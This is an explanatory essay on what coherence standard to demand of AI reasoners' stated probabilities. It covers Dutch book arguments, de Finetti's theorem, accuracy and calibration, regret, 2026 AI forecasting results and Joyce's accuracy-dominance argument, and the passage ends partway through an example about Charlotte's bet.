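# What standard of coherence should we demand from AI reasoners?

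## How bets test whether beliefs fit together

In probability theory, a set of degrees of belief is coherent when nobody can combine bets at the odds those beliefs imply into a guaranteed loss for the believer. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it as a theorem in 1931. Both were thinking of people, but the test applies just as well to AI systems, because a language model will give a probability for almost any claim, and two of its answers can conflict even when nobody knows whether either claim is true. We still have to decide how strict the test should be, because a "guaranteed" loss could mean a loss in fact, a loss in every case that logic allows, or a loss in every case the reasoner has not yet ruled out.

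### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ramsey and de Finetti gave the number a meaning by tying it to a price. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A reasoner with credence 0.70 in rain values this bet at 0.70 and will either buy or sell it at that price, where selling means promising to pay out 1 if it rains. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti gives the example of someone who sets the ratio of price to payout at 0.30. This person will promise 100 liras to anyone who pays 30, and will just as readily pay 30 for the same promise. Someone who expected only to buy would have a reason to quote a low price, but not knowing which side the other party will take removes that reason.

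*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, compares a bet to a pair of scales, which balance at the price where the reasoner is indifferent between buying and selling. But the book rejects defining belief by that price. Someone who is confident that they will buy no bets today should not pay close to 1 for a bet on that claim, because buying it would make the claim false. Someone a few pence short of the bus fare may sensibly accept terrible odds for a chance of riding home. The price is therefore an imperfect measure of belief, and it works best when the bet does not affect what it is about and each unit of money is worth as much as the last. For a language model's stated probabilities, the bets can stay hypothetical, which removes some of these faults, because we need only work out what would follow if the probabilities were prices.

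A user might ask a language model for the probability of rain tomorrow and get 0.70, then, in a separate conversation, ask for the probability of no rain and get 0.35. Neither answer looks odd by itself. But a bettor can sell the model a bet on rain for 0.70 and a bet on no rain for 0.35, each of which pays 1 if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so the model pays 1.05, gets back 1, and loses 0.05 whether or not it rains.

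This is a Dutch book: a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together lose money in every world under consideration. A "world" here is a complete assignment of true or false to the claims in question, so the example has two. If the model's answers had summed to 0.95, the bettor would have bought both bets from it instead. De Finetti's own example is a competition that can end in a win, a draw or a defeat. Someone who prices these outcomes at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 lets a competitor pay 90 liras for a certain 100, and someone who prices them at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40 pays the competitor 110 liras for a certain 100.

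The bettor doesn't need a weather forecast. Hájek points out in his survey *Dutch Book Arguments* that the bettor may even be a bumbling idiot who hits on the right bets by accident. A bettor who knew tomorrow's weather could take money from almost anyone, coherent or not, but the same bets would not win in other weather. In the rain example, the fault is entirely in the model's two numbers. Buying the no-rain bet for 0.35 leaves the model as well off, in either weather, as selling the rain bet for 0.65. So the model is buying the rain bet for 0.70 when it is prepared to sell the same bet for 0.65. Several philosophers who follow Ramsey think the real defect is that the model values the same bet in two ways, and that the lost money is a vivid way to show this.

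### De Finetti's theorem

Adding up two prices is easy enough, but for a long list of overlapping claims it is not obvious what to add. De Finetti's theorem covers any finite list. Suppose a reasoner has credences c₁, …, cₘ in m claims. In a given world, let wⱼ be 1 if claim j is true there and 0 if it is false. The bettor picks a stake sⱼ for each claim, positive where the reasoner buys the bet and negative where it sells. The reasoner's gain in that world is then

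s₁(w₁ − c₁) + s₂(w₂ − c₂) + … + sₘ(wₘ − cₘ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative in every world. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves with little more than school mathematics that exactly one of two things must hold. Either a Dutch book exists, or there are weights on the worlds, none of them negative and all together summing to 1, such that each credence equals the weighted average of its claim's truth values:

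cⱼ = u₁ × (value of claim j in world 1) + … + uₙ × (value of claim j in world n).

The weights u₁, …, uₙ are probabilities, one for each world. So a reasoner is safe from sure loss exactly when some way of spreading a total probability of 1 over the worlds reproduces every credence on its list. The familiar rules of probability follow from this. For instance, a claim that is true in every world must get credence 1, and if A and B are never true in the same world, the credence in "A or B" must be the sum of the credences in A and in B.

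For the claims "rain" and "no rain", the rainy world has the values (1, 0) and the dry world has (0, 1). Weighting the rainy world by u and the dry world by 1 − u gives the averages (u, 1 − u), so any coherent pair must sum to 1. The model's 0.70 for rain requires u = 0.70, but its 0.35 for no rain requires u = 0.65, so no single weight gives both numbers.

If the model had answered 0.70 for rain and 0.30 for no rain, then for any stakes s₁ and s₂ the bettor chose, it would gain 0.30s₁ − 0.30s₂ if it rained and −0.70s₁ + 0.70s₂ if it did not. The average of these two amounts, weighted by 0.70 and 0.30, is zero. They therefore cannot both be negative, so the bettor cannot guarantee a win. The same argument works for any number of claims, since the coefficient of each stake averages to cⱼ − cⱼ = 0.

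The opposite direction, from incoherence to a Dutch book, is easiest to see geometrically. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, presents it that way. Each pair of credences is a point on a plane, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The model's pair, (0.70, 0.35), lies off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.675, 0.325). The model's pair exceeds that point by 0.025 for each claim, and these differences give the stakes for the bets to sell the model, which are equal for both claims. At stakes of 0.025 the model loses 0.00125 whatever the weather, and at stakes of 1 it loses the 0.05 already worked out. With more claims, the coherent credences form a higher-dimensional solid whose corners are the possible worlds. Any point outside the solid has a nearest point on it, and the difference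 between the two gives stakes at which the model loses in every world.

The argument must also show that coherent reasoners are safe from sure loss. Hájek calls leaving this out a "gaping loophole", because if coherent reasoners were open to sure loss as well, the threat of it would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek credits John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman with proving this half, in independent papers published in 1955. Mundici disputes this common attribution, saying that de Finetti had proved both halves in 1931, and gives the page numbers. This evidence looks decisive for finite lists.

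The theorem leaves a reasoner plenty of freedom, because coherence rules out some combinations of beliefs but seldom leaves only one. Suppose the model's credence is 0.70 in rain and 0.60 in strong wind. Its credence in both together can be anything from 0.30 to 0.60, the smallest and largest overlaps that the two numbers permit. De Finetti showed that the permissible credences in a further claim always form an interval, sometimes a single point, and that the interval is empty when the earlier credences were already incoherent.

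### Four choices in every standard

De Finetti's definition of "no sure loss" involves four separate choices, and changing any one of them gives a different standard of coherence.

Which possible worlds count depends on how much logic, mathematics or fact a world has to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example "if b has F then something has F". Propositional logic, which deals only with how "and", "or", "not" and "if" join whole sentences, allows a world where that sentence is false. A fuller logic that looks inside sentences does not. Even the fuller logic allows a world where "Nothing is both red and green all over" is false, though most people would say it could not be. The theorem works with any of these lists of worlds, and *Interpretation of De Finetti coherence criterion in Łukasiewicz logic* (2010) notes in its abstract that de Finetti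 defined coherence over an arbitrary set of possible worlds. The choice still has large effects, because the bettor has to win in every world on the list, and each added world makes that harder. If the list contained only the actual world, every credence short of certainty in the truth would lead to a sure loss.

De Finetti's standard counts beliefs as incoherent only if some set of acceptable bets loses in every world. A stricter standard also forbids weak Dutch books, which are sets of acceptable bets that lose in at least one world and gain in none.

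**Which bets the reasoner must accept.** In de Finetti's set-up, the reasoner must buy or sell any amount of a bet at the price it states. It must also accept any combination of bets that it would accept one at a time, which philosophers call the package principle. The rain example relies on this principle, because the model agreed only to two separate purchases that together amount to paying 1.05 for a certain 1. The principle can fail for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus and would take either of two 2-dollar bets but not both. The problem is worse with infinitely many bets. Hájek retells a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Each further piece is worth taking, but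 she is expelled if she takes them all. Allowing only finite packages avoids Eve's problem, and assuming that the reasoner values only money, and every unit equally, avoids the bus passenger's. A standard may also let the reasoner set a lower price for buying than for selling, instead of a single price for both.

The theorem proves that a losing combination of bets exists, but not that anyone can find it. The bets against the rain pair are easy to find. But Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara argued in 1979 that a bettor might have to know some very complicated logical truth to exploit a reasoner, in which case the reasoner might never lose money through its incoherence. A standard can count every possible bettor, including one with unlimited time to calculate, or only those who could work out the bets with the computing power they have. It must also limit what bettors know. Usually, they may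 know no more than the reasoner about contingent facts, such as the weather.

### The imaginary model's answers

The model from the rain example has answered some other questions as well. Its answers, in full:

| Claim | The model's answer | What decides the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain in the town tomorrow; it will not | 0.70; 0.35 | Tomorrow's weather |
| 2^32 + 1 is prime | 0.60 | Arithmetic: the number is 641 × 6,700,417 |
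| The 10^100th decimal digit of pi is even | 0.50 | Arithmetic, though nobody has calculated the digit |
| An earthquake of magnitude 8 will strike Paris tomorrow | Exactly 0 | Tomorrow's events |
| A given firm will survive for five years | 0.2 to 0.6 | The next five years |

The rain pair is incoherent by de Finetti's standard. The other answers are harder to judge, because so much depends on the four choices.

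Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 2^32 + 1, or 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641 and so is not prime. Propositional logic still allows a world where "2^32 + 1 is prime" is true, because it ignores the sentence's internal structure, but mathematics as a whole does not. Mathematics also determines the digit of pi, but a bettor would have to compute that digit before using it to profit from the model's 0.50. Whether the earthquake answer is coherent depends on whether a price fails the test when it exposes the model to a possible loss with no possible gain. At a credence of exactly 0, the model would give away for nothing a bet that costs it 1 if the earthquake happens. The model will buy a bet on the firm's survival for 0.2 or less and sell one for 0.6 or more, but it won't trade at prices in between, so it doesn't give the single price that de Finetti's test requires.

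### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

If the worlds on the list obey every law of logic, the theorem requires a reasoner to be logically omniscient, which means certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from its beliefs. A logical truth has the value 1 in all of these worlds, so its weighted average is 1 and no other credence is safe. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is, so the credence in B cannot be lower than the credence in A. If the worlds also obey all of mathematics, the reasoner must be certain of every mathematical theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Hájek accepts this consequence and describes this kind of rationality as an ideal for logically omniscient agents rather than for humans.

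Real reasoners are often uncertain about claims that logic or mathematics already settles, as a mathematician is about a conjecture or a programmer is about untested code. This logical uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the betting test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable on that evidence, but in every logically possible world it loses to a bettor on the correct side, while a blind guess of 1 or 0 might be right and lose nothing. If avoiding sure loss were all that mattered, the person would do better to guess than to admit doubt.

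In the rain pair, the model put two values on what was in effect one bet. Someone who is fairly but not completely confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, and has never heard that it has been proved, need not be doing anything like that, because a single credence in one sentence is enough to break the rule. The encyclopedia's entry treats this as a limit on the idea that every incoherence is a kind of self-contradiction. The limit is important for AI systems because so much of what people ask of them is mathematics, code and long chains of inference.

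### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

De Finetti compared his theory to formal logic, which can't settle whether Socrates is a man or a tree. Logic requires only that anyone who accepts that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes also accept that Socrates is a snake. Coherence doesn't depend on the facts either. Two other qualities of a reasoner's probabilities are easy to confuse with coherence.

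Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Suppose it rains tomorrow. Another model that had answered 0.01 for rain and 0.99 for no rain would be coherent, but it would score about 0.98 on each answer, close to the worst possible score of 1. The incoherent answers of 0.70 for rain and 0.35 for no rain would score 0.09 and about 0.12.

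A reasoner is calibrated if, over many claims, its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives 0.70 turn out true. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 0.30 for rain and 0.70 for no rain every morning is coherent and calibrated, but the forecasts never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Their average Brier score for rain is 0.21. A colleague who announces a 0.90 chance of rain before every wet day and 0.10 before every dry one scores 0.01, which is far more accurate. Yet the colleague is poorly calibrated, because it rained on every day given 0.90 and on none given 0.10.

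Making the model's forecasts coherent also makes them more accurate, but only slightly in this example. Replacing its 0.70 and 0.35 with the nearest coherent pair, 0.675 and 0.325, lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.00125 whether or not it rains. A much larger improvement would require more information about the weather.

An examiner can check coherence before the outcomes are known. Anyone can find the fault in the rain pair tonight from the two answers alone, but nobody can calculate the Brier scores until tomorrow, and we may have to wait five years to score the forecast of the firm's survival.

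## Judging a reasoner by what it loses in the actual world

An early check on coherence is useful only if coherence is worth having. The simplest rival standard is to judge a reasoner only by how accurate its probabilities are in the actual world. On this view, a guaranteed loss to an imaginary bettor doesn't count against the reasoner.

### The case for counting only real losses

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig compare two people's beliefs about AIDS. One assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 per cent to the claim that it does. The other assigns 99.9 per cent to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1 per cent to the claim that it does not. Only the first person is coherent, since the second's probabilities add up to 100.9 per cent. But the second person would give patients antiretroviral drugs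 and the first would not. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki, which held a belief like the first person's, failed to start treatment in time.

People who consult a language model about rain, a drug or an investment gain or lose depending on what happens next. A user who takes an umbrella after hearing a 0.70 probability of rain is no worse off if the model gave 0.35 for no rain in another conversation. The two probabilities add up to 1.05, but few people ever deal with a bookmaker, and the model would lose the extra 0.05 only if somebody bet against both answers.

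Incoherent prices cost money when bettors can trade on them. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay 1 dollar if a given outcome occurs. If one share in each candidate in an election costs 0.95 dollars in total, a trader can buy the whole set and be certain of receiving 1 dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) estimated that traders had made about 40 million dollars from mispricing of this general kind. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) estimated only 1.12 million dollars over a longer period, and 291,424 dollars for the year starting in April 2024, which it used for comparison with the earlier estimate.

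The difference comes mostly from what each counted. Saguillo allowed a trader to leave out unlikely candidates. Gebele and colleagues required either a complete set of shares bought within ten minutes, or a swap through Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying. A trader who leaves out a candidate can still lose, so the lower figure is closer to a count of true Dutch books. Neither figure measures how much a single reasoner loses through incoherence, because a market's prices come from many traders who disagree.

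### Has incoherence cost people anything?

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They included inconsistent preferences as well as inconsistent probabilities. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory pay a little for each swap and keep swapping forever, which economists call a money pump. The search found 107 articles on the subject, and none of them showed this happening to anyone.

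They found 1,036 articles on a different inconsistency, preference reversal, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Such reversals can lose people money. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, but values A at 3 dollars and B at 5. A trader sells them B for 5 dollars, swaps it for A, and buys A back for 3, leaving them with no ticket and 2 dollars poorer. Only four of the articles tested whether people lost money this way, and in those experiments people learned fast. In one, the rate of reversals started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. None of a further 200 articles, on whether adding an irrelevant option changes people's choices, demonstrated a loss.

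The three psychologists then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one, an experiment, deserved a closer look. Its participants bet hypothetical money as if "A and B" could be more probable than A alone. An older experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found much the same with real payoffs.

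This is weaker evidence for ignoring coherence than the large number of articles makes it seem. Almost none of the 1,036 articles reported a test of whether incoherence harms people, and Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. In the four experiments that did test this, people lost money until they learned to stop. A language model may not learn to stop, because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and it may carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. Most of the literature is also about preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

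In one study that does bear on probabilities, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, and whether the estimates agreed with medical research. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. By contrast, among the 15 language models that Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Berg and colleagues also found that the male participants' beliefs did not explain whether they had taken the test. Their study is therefore a poor guide to how much incoherence harms decisions, because beliefs that don't affect a decision can't make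 it better or worse.

Arkes and colleagues argue that coherence is worth having when it serves some further goal, such as staying alive, and that we have to show case by case that it does. For example, male fish of one species watch their rivals fight, and if A beats B and B beats C, they infer that A would beat C. A fish that reasons this way can avoid a dangerous opponent.

### Average scores and regret

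We can judge a reasoner by its results by asking it many questions, waiting for the outcomes and averaging its Brier scores. But the average means little by itself, because some questions are much easier than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, therefore compares each model with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen.

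Regret extends this comparison to a whole set of rivals. It is the reasoner's total loss minus the total loss of the rival strategy that did best in hindsight. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on three of them.

| Strategy | Forecasts on the 3 wet days | Forecasts on the 7 dry days | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 0.80 each day | 0.80 once, 0.20 six times | 1.00 |
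| Always say 0.50 | 0.50 each day | 0.50 each day | 2.50 |
| Always say 0.30 | 0.30 each day | 0.30 each day | 2.10 |
| Copy the television forecast | 0.90 each day | 0.60 once, 0.10 six times | 0.45 |

The forecaster's regret is 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55, or 0.055 a day. If we left out the television forecast, the best rival would score 2.10 and the regret would be −1.10, which would make the forecaster look excellent. If we added a rival with perfect foresight, the regret would be 1.00, and we would be blaming the forecaster for not knowing the future. The fairness of the standard therefore depends on the list of rivals, which should contain strategies that somebody could have followed.

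Regret is easy to calculate for weather forecasts because the forecast doesn't change the weather. It is harder to calculate for decisions because we see only the reward from the chosen option. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a case where regret is a poor guide. An AI system can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or it can take a box that contains 1 if the system's own program chooses the guaranteed 0.5 in this situation, and nothing otherwise. A program that always takes the 0.5 builds up regret of 0.5 per round, because regret is calculated as if taking the box would have given it 1. But whenever the program takes the box, it gets nothing.

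Oesterheld and colleagues propose a test that uses only the rewards a system actually receives. Before each choice the system estimates its reward, and in the long run these estimates must not, on average, exceed what it receives. It must also keep trying any strategy on its list whose predicted reward keeps exceeding the system's own estimate, and may go on rejecting that strategy only if the strategy's results fall further and further short of the predictions. A system that passes learns to take the certain 0.5 almost every time. It also eventually avoids Dutch books, so attention to real rewards alone gives some protection against sure loss. The test's weakness is that it guarantees nothing about any particular choice, or about the first million choices.

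### How AI forecasters score in 2026

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses what the research group Epoch AI describes as "market" questions from prediction platforms and "dataset" questions that a program generates from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. Forecasts are scored on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Answering 0.50 every time scores 50 per cent, and perfect foresight scores 100. When they introduced the index, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 70.6 per cent and the best AI systems 67.9.

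That lead has since shrunk or disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison is indirect, though. The superforecasters answered in 2024, and the newest systems had not answered any of the same questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the parity claim compares improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats.

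The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this difficulty by giving both sides the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, does the same for ten professionals, and compares the two teams on a scale where zero means they did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the summer score statistically indistinguishable from zero, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

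A rival that just repeats the current market price, which ForecastBench gives forecasters on market questions, has proved harder to beat. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than this rival. None had demonstrably done better after a correction for the 527 comparisons. With this rival on the list, most of these forecasters have positive regret, including many whose scores look respectable beside the superforecasters'.

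### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose you pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and it lands tails. You would have been better off refusing, but you made no mistake. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, uses this distinction to argue against any standard that counts only the actual world. Under such a standard, you would be irrational whenever another option was in fact better, which confuses the best thing to do with the rational thing to do. On Pettigrew's rough account, being rational means doing "the best that you can within the bounds of your limited resources", as judged from your own limited perspective. Pettigrew would therefore count every world that you have not yet ruled out.

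Defenders of the actual-world standard can reply that luck averages out. Suppose one forecaster gives heads 0.50 on every toss of a fair coin and another gives it 0.90. On a single toss, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score half the time. Over ten tosses, that forecaster needs at least eight heads to score better, which happens about one time in 18. Over 100 tosses, it takes at least 71 heads, which happens about one time in 60,000. The reply works well here because the error is large. A forecaster who says 0.55 instead of 0.90 would still beat the correct 0.50 in about 31 per cent of runs of 100 tosses.

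Differences between good forecasters tend to be small, and there are usually few questions to compare them on. Metaculus had 99 shared questions in spring 2026, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its forecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races if one candidate wins in Alaska, and 0.108 if the other does. Profits can also mislead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that his AI turned 35 dollars into 2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the founder, but if enough people run such systems, a few will get rich by chance, and we will hear about those.

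We cannot always wait for more results. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved between January and May 2026, so a good score there is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade. We may never learn how a patient would have fared on a different drug. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to trust a model's answer can check the model's record on similar questions, if it has one, but cannot score the answer itself.

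### How the imaginary model fares

The rain pair's two Brier scores will add up to about 0.21 if it rains and about 0.91 if it stays dry. The incoherence accounts for only 0.00125 of either total, so it is a trivial fault under this standard unless somebody actually bets against both answers.

The probability of 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime" scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.50. A rival reasoner that divided by each prime in turn would have found the factor 641 on the 116th attempt and scored zero.

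Nobody will probably ever score the answer about the 10^100th digit of pi, so the best we can do is judge the habit behind it. On remote digits that computers have reached, always giving 0.50 to "even" scores exactly 0.25 per digit, and a rival could do better only by calculating the digits or finding a pattern that nobody has found yet.

A model that gives a magnitude-8 earthquake in Paris zero probability will almost certainly get a perfect score if it is judged on results alone. A more cautious model that gives the earthquake a one-in-a-million chance will score worse, by a millionth of a millionth, on every day the earthquake doesn't happen.

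The answer about the firm will be hard to score even when the five years are up, because a Brier score needs a single probability and the model gave a range. We could score the midpoint, 0.4, which would get 0.36 if the firm survived and 0.16 if it failed, but the model never gave that answer.

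## No sure loss across the logically possible worlds

The incoherence of the rain pair has trivial practical consequences. Under plain coherence, de Finetti's own standard, it is a fault regardless of those consequences, because some set of bets at the model's prices loses in every logically possible world. Defenders of this standard treat the sure loss as a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs themselves, not as a prediction that incoherent reasoners will go broke.

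### Why the money is beside the point

Ramsey mentioned the betting loss only in passing. His main objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that the choices of people who break the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered".

The argument would be easy to answer if money were what mattered, because a reasoner can refuse to bet or may happen to meet bettors who offer it good deals. If someone buys the two rain bets from the model instead of selling them to it, the model collects 0.70 and 0.35, pays out 1, and gains 0.05 whether or not it rains. Hájek calls this a Czech book and notes that it seems to support incoherence as strongly as the Dutch book counts against it. His solution is to assume that reasoners accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent reasoner with credences of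 0.70 and 0.30 can then also make a sure gain, by buying the bets from a careless seller for 0.65 and 0.30. Incoherence therefore brings a risk of sure loss without any chance of sure gain that coherent reasoners lack.

Hájek's solution still assumes that somebody is betting. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If such an agent thinks rain is more likely than "rain or snow", its beliefs are surely flawed, and the flaw can't be an inconsistency in its preferences, because it has none. A language model that has nothing to gain or lose from its answer may be such an agent.

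Christensen rejects the view that a belief consists partly in a willingness to bet, which would mean that nobody can have beliefs without preferences. He argues that if a strong belief in rain is defined by its usual effects, those effects include a strong belief in "rain or snow" as much as a willingness to bet. It would then be impossible to believe strongly in rain without believing strongly in "rain or snow", and a rule against doing so would be pointless. Anyone who thinks that people can break the laws of probability should therefore also accept that people can have a belief without the willingness to bet that usually accompanies it.

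Christensen's own argument starts from the idea that beliefs can justify regarding certain bets as fair, even for someone who never bets. Other things being equal, a credence of 2/3 in rain justifies regarding a bet on rain at two to one as fair. If anyone can work out from a set of odds alone how to inflict a sure loss, those odds are defective. If one person's beliefs justify all of those odds, the beliefs are defective too. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether it actually rains, so the fault lies within the beliefs, as it does when someone believes two contradictory things. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for coherence and says that it is not a knock-down proof.

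The bus passenger who would take either of two bets but not both is a problem for this argument, because beliefs that justify each bet alone may not justify taking all the bets together. In 2004 Christensen therefore limited the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every unit of it equally. Christensen reasoned that if incoherent beliefs are defective in these agents, they are defective in everyone. The encyclopedia's entry rejects this last step because a simple agent's beliefs justify bets only in combination with its values, so the fault might lie in the combination rather than in the beliefs.

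The entry also credits Brian Hedden with noticing that the argument assumes part of its conclusion. The usual reason for calling 0.70 a fair price for the rain bet is that it makes the expected gain zero: 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0. But this calculation uses 0.30 as the credence in no rain, and the model's answer was 0.35. With the model's numbers, the expected gain from buying the bet at price x is 0.70(1 − x) − 0.35x, which is zero when x is 2/3. The same method prices the no-rain bet at 1/3. These prices add up to 1, so a model that set its prices this way would be safe from a Dutch book on the pair even though its answers were incoherent.

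Christensen anticipates a version of this worry and replies that people can see the link between a credence and a fair price without knowing any probability theory. That seems right for the probabilities a language model states. A user who is told the chance of rain is "70 per cent" will take 0.70 as the fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, without asking how likely the model thinks it is to stay dry.

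### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce argues from accuracy, without using prices. One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world. Joyce argues that it is irrational to hold dominated credences, because accuracy is the one quality that everybody wants from beliefs. He published the argument in 1998 and repaired it in *Accuracy and Coherence* (Joyce, 2009), after finding that some of its assumptions were poorly justified and stronger than necessary.

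The nearest coherent pair, which we have already seen to be slightly more accurate in either kind of weather, therefore dominates the model's answers about rain:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total Brier score if it rains | Total Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.35 | 0.0900 + 0.1225 = 0.21250 | 0.4900 + 0.4225 = 0.91250 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.105625 + 0.105625 = 0.21125 | 0.455625 + 0.455625 = 0.91125 |
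| Improvement | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |

The improvement is the same in both columns because of Pythagoras' theorem. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, its total Brier score is its squared distance from the corner that represents the actual weather, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for dry. The shortest path from the model's point to the line of coherent pairs meets that line at a right angle. The squared distance from the model's point to either corner is therefore the squared distance from the nearest coherent point to that corner plus the squared length of that path, which is 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

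This works for any finite list of claims. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast dominates it. They also proved the converse, which the argument needs just as much, that no rival dominates a coherent forecast or even matches it in every world and beats it in some. For example, a credence of exactly 0 in the Paris earthquake is coherent, and any other credence scores worse in the worlds where the earthquake doesn't happen.

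The proof covers the Brier score and every other continuous "proper" scoring rule. Under a proper rule, people expect their best score when they announce their actual credence. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.60. This person expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 from announcing 0.60 and 0.2425 from announcing 0.65, and so has no reason to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, and the person would do better by exaggerating. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that it cannot be weakened further.

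Whether a rival dominates the rain pair depends on the choice of rule. Under the plain-distance rule, the pair's penalty is 0.65 if it rains and 1.35 if it stays dry. These two penalties add up to 2 for any pair of credences, so a rival that did better in one kind of weather would do worse in the other, and none dominates the model's answers. The accuracy argument is therefore only as strong as the case for proper rules, though a rule that rewards exaggeration is a poor measure of how good people's beliefs are.

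Dominance is also a poor guide to repairing a fault. The obvious correction to the model's answers is to keep 0.70 for rain and lower the other credence to 0.30, but this worsens the total score from 0.9125 to 0.98 if it stays dry. The only coherent pairs that beat the model's answers in both kinds of weather put the probability of rain between about 0.6740 and 0.6755. The philosopher Anna Mahtani points out in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* (2020) that other virtues may compete with accuracy, and fit with the evidence is one candidate. If the model had excellent evidence that the chance of rain was exactly 0.70, adopting any of those pairs would mean ignoring it. It would be better to lower the 0.35 to 0.30 and accept the risk of a worse score.

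Joyce means the scores to be used for evaluating other people's beliefs, and doesn't suppose that people choose their beliefs to get a good score. An examiner would use the scores on a language model in the same way.

### Charlotte's bet

Both arguments depend on what happens "in every possible world", a phrase that is less clear than it looks. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is 0.75. She isn't completely sure of her own state of mind, so her credence that her credence is 0.75 is only 0.80. A bettor gives her 0.80 in return for her promise to pay 1 if her credence about London is in fact 0.75. Her credences make this a fair bet, but she loses 0.20 because her credence about London is 0.75.

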